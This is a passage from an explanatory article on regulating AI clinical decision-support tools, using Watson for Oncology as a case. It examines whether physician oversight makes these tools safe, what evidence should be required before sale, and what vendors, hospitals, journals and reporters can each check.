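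The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight for AI in devices that need this independent approval. These requirements were originally due to apply to such devices in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. As of December 2026, they don't yet bind medical products.

### "The doctor makes the final decision"

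Topol's argument for exempting Watson appears in some form in almost every defense of a medical answer system. It is a good argument if the doctor knows enough to recognize a bad recommendation, has the information and time to check it, and is free to reject it. The oncologists in Florida and Bangkok met most of these conditions, although even they couldn't see how Watson had reached its advice.

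Andrew Norden of IBM also thought that computing systems needed "a measure of expert human oversight", as he told STAT in the interview reprinted by Scientific American. The Mongolian hospital had no cancer expert to provide it. A doctor there made the final decision in a legal sense, but almost always followed Watson's recommendation.

Suppose a system gives dangerous advice for 5 percent of 10,000 patients, or 500 people. If doctors catch 90 percent of these errors, the advice reaches 50 patients. If they catch 20 percent, it reaches 400. The seller can truthfully say in both cases that a doctor made the final decision. A hospital can estimate how many errors its own doctors would catch by giving them past cases with advice known to be wrong, as described earlier.

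The FDA discusses automation bias in its guidance and warns that urgency makes it worse. But a company can claim the exemption without measuring how often doctors catch errors, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice.

The sentence can also shift the blame without making patients safer. Evans and Ossorio expected companies to label their software for use "only under the supervision of a physician". A doctor who relied mainly on the software would then be using it outside its label. That is legal, but the doctor, rather than the manufacturer, is generally liable for any injury. The doctor could therefore be liable for the errors of a system that no regulator had reviewed and whose reasoning the doctor couldn't check, and the company would have less reason to prevent those errors.

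Letting doctors overrule a system isn't always safer. Evans and Ossorio point out that a doctor may know something about the patient that the software doesn't, but may also be ignoring well-established evidence. Penda's clinicians, for example, often failed to act fully on sound alerts. Human review therefore affects how well the system performs, so someone has to test it along with the software.

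### How much proof before sale?

The best argument for light regulation is that delay can also harm patients. If a tool prevents serious errors, everyone who could have used it during a two-year review loses that benefit. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb opposed the 2022 guidance, arguing that treating advanced tools as devices could keep them out of electronic medical records, where they might be most useful. Evans and Ossorio, who wanted clearer standards, also worried that if the FDA assumed all sophisticated software was unexplainable, companies would have little reason to make it easier to explain.

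Frequent updates also make review difficult, because hospitals would be left using old versions if every new one needed a full review. Review is still workable, because since 2022 US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. In the plan, a company can specify which changes it will make and which tests each new version has to pass.

The case for requiring proof before sale is based on Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold for three years without an independent study. According to Fierce Healthcare, Reshma Ramachandran, a physician who co-chaired a National Physicians Alliance group on the FDA, told STAT that AI needed "that third-party check and transparency" until doctors understood how it worked.

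The amount of proof should depend on how well users can catch a mistake. A search tool that shows specialists the relevant page of a guideline needs little more than a check that it finds the right page. For a system that advises generalists or patients, the seller should publish an independent test on unseen cases before the first sale, with severe errors listed separately. The seller should then run a controlled study during early use. For most products, this testing would take months rather than years, and it would probably have exposed Watson's main faults before 50 hospitals signed up. American law doesn't require such testing for exempt software, so for now buyers have to require it themselves.

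### What each party can check

Each of the groups below has access to evidence that the others lack.

| Who | What they can check | A case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Whether every advertised number has a definition, a sample size, a date and a software version | Pieces' hallucination rate |
| Hospitals | Whether the system works with their own patients, and how often their staff catch its errors | Watson's advice to use drugs that Korean insurance didn't cover |
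| Journals | Whether the abstract reports excluded patients, second reviews and the authors' ties to the seller | The 93 percent agreement at Manipal |
| Reporters | Which product a claim refers to, who is using it, and whether anyone independent has tested it | IBM's count of "about 100 hospitals" |

Vendors have the most information and the strongest reason to present it favorably. Journals can ask researchers for the study plan they wrote before seeing any results, and print it with the paper. Reporters can talk to former customers, whom the seller is unlikely to mention.

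Hospitals can report faults only if their contracts allow it. Evans and Ossorio found that sellers of electronic record systems often included gag clauses and broad confidentiality terms that kept customers from discussing safety problems. They wanted the FDA to make companies give up these terms in return for the exemption, because exempt software is also outside the agency's usual system for reporting harm. A hospital can also refuse any clause that would stop it from warning other hospitals about a dangerous answer.
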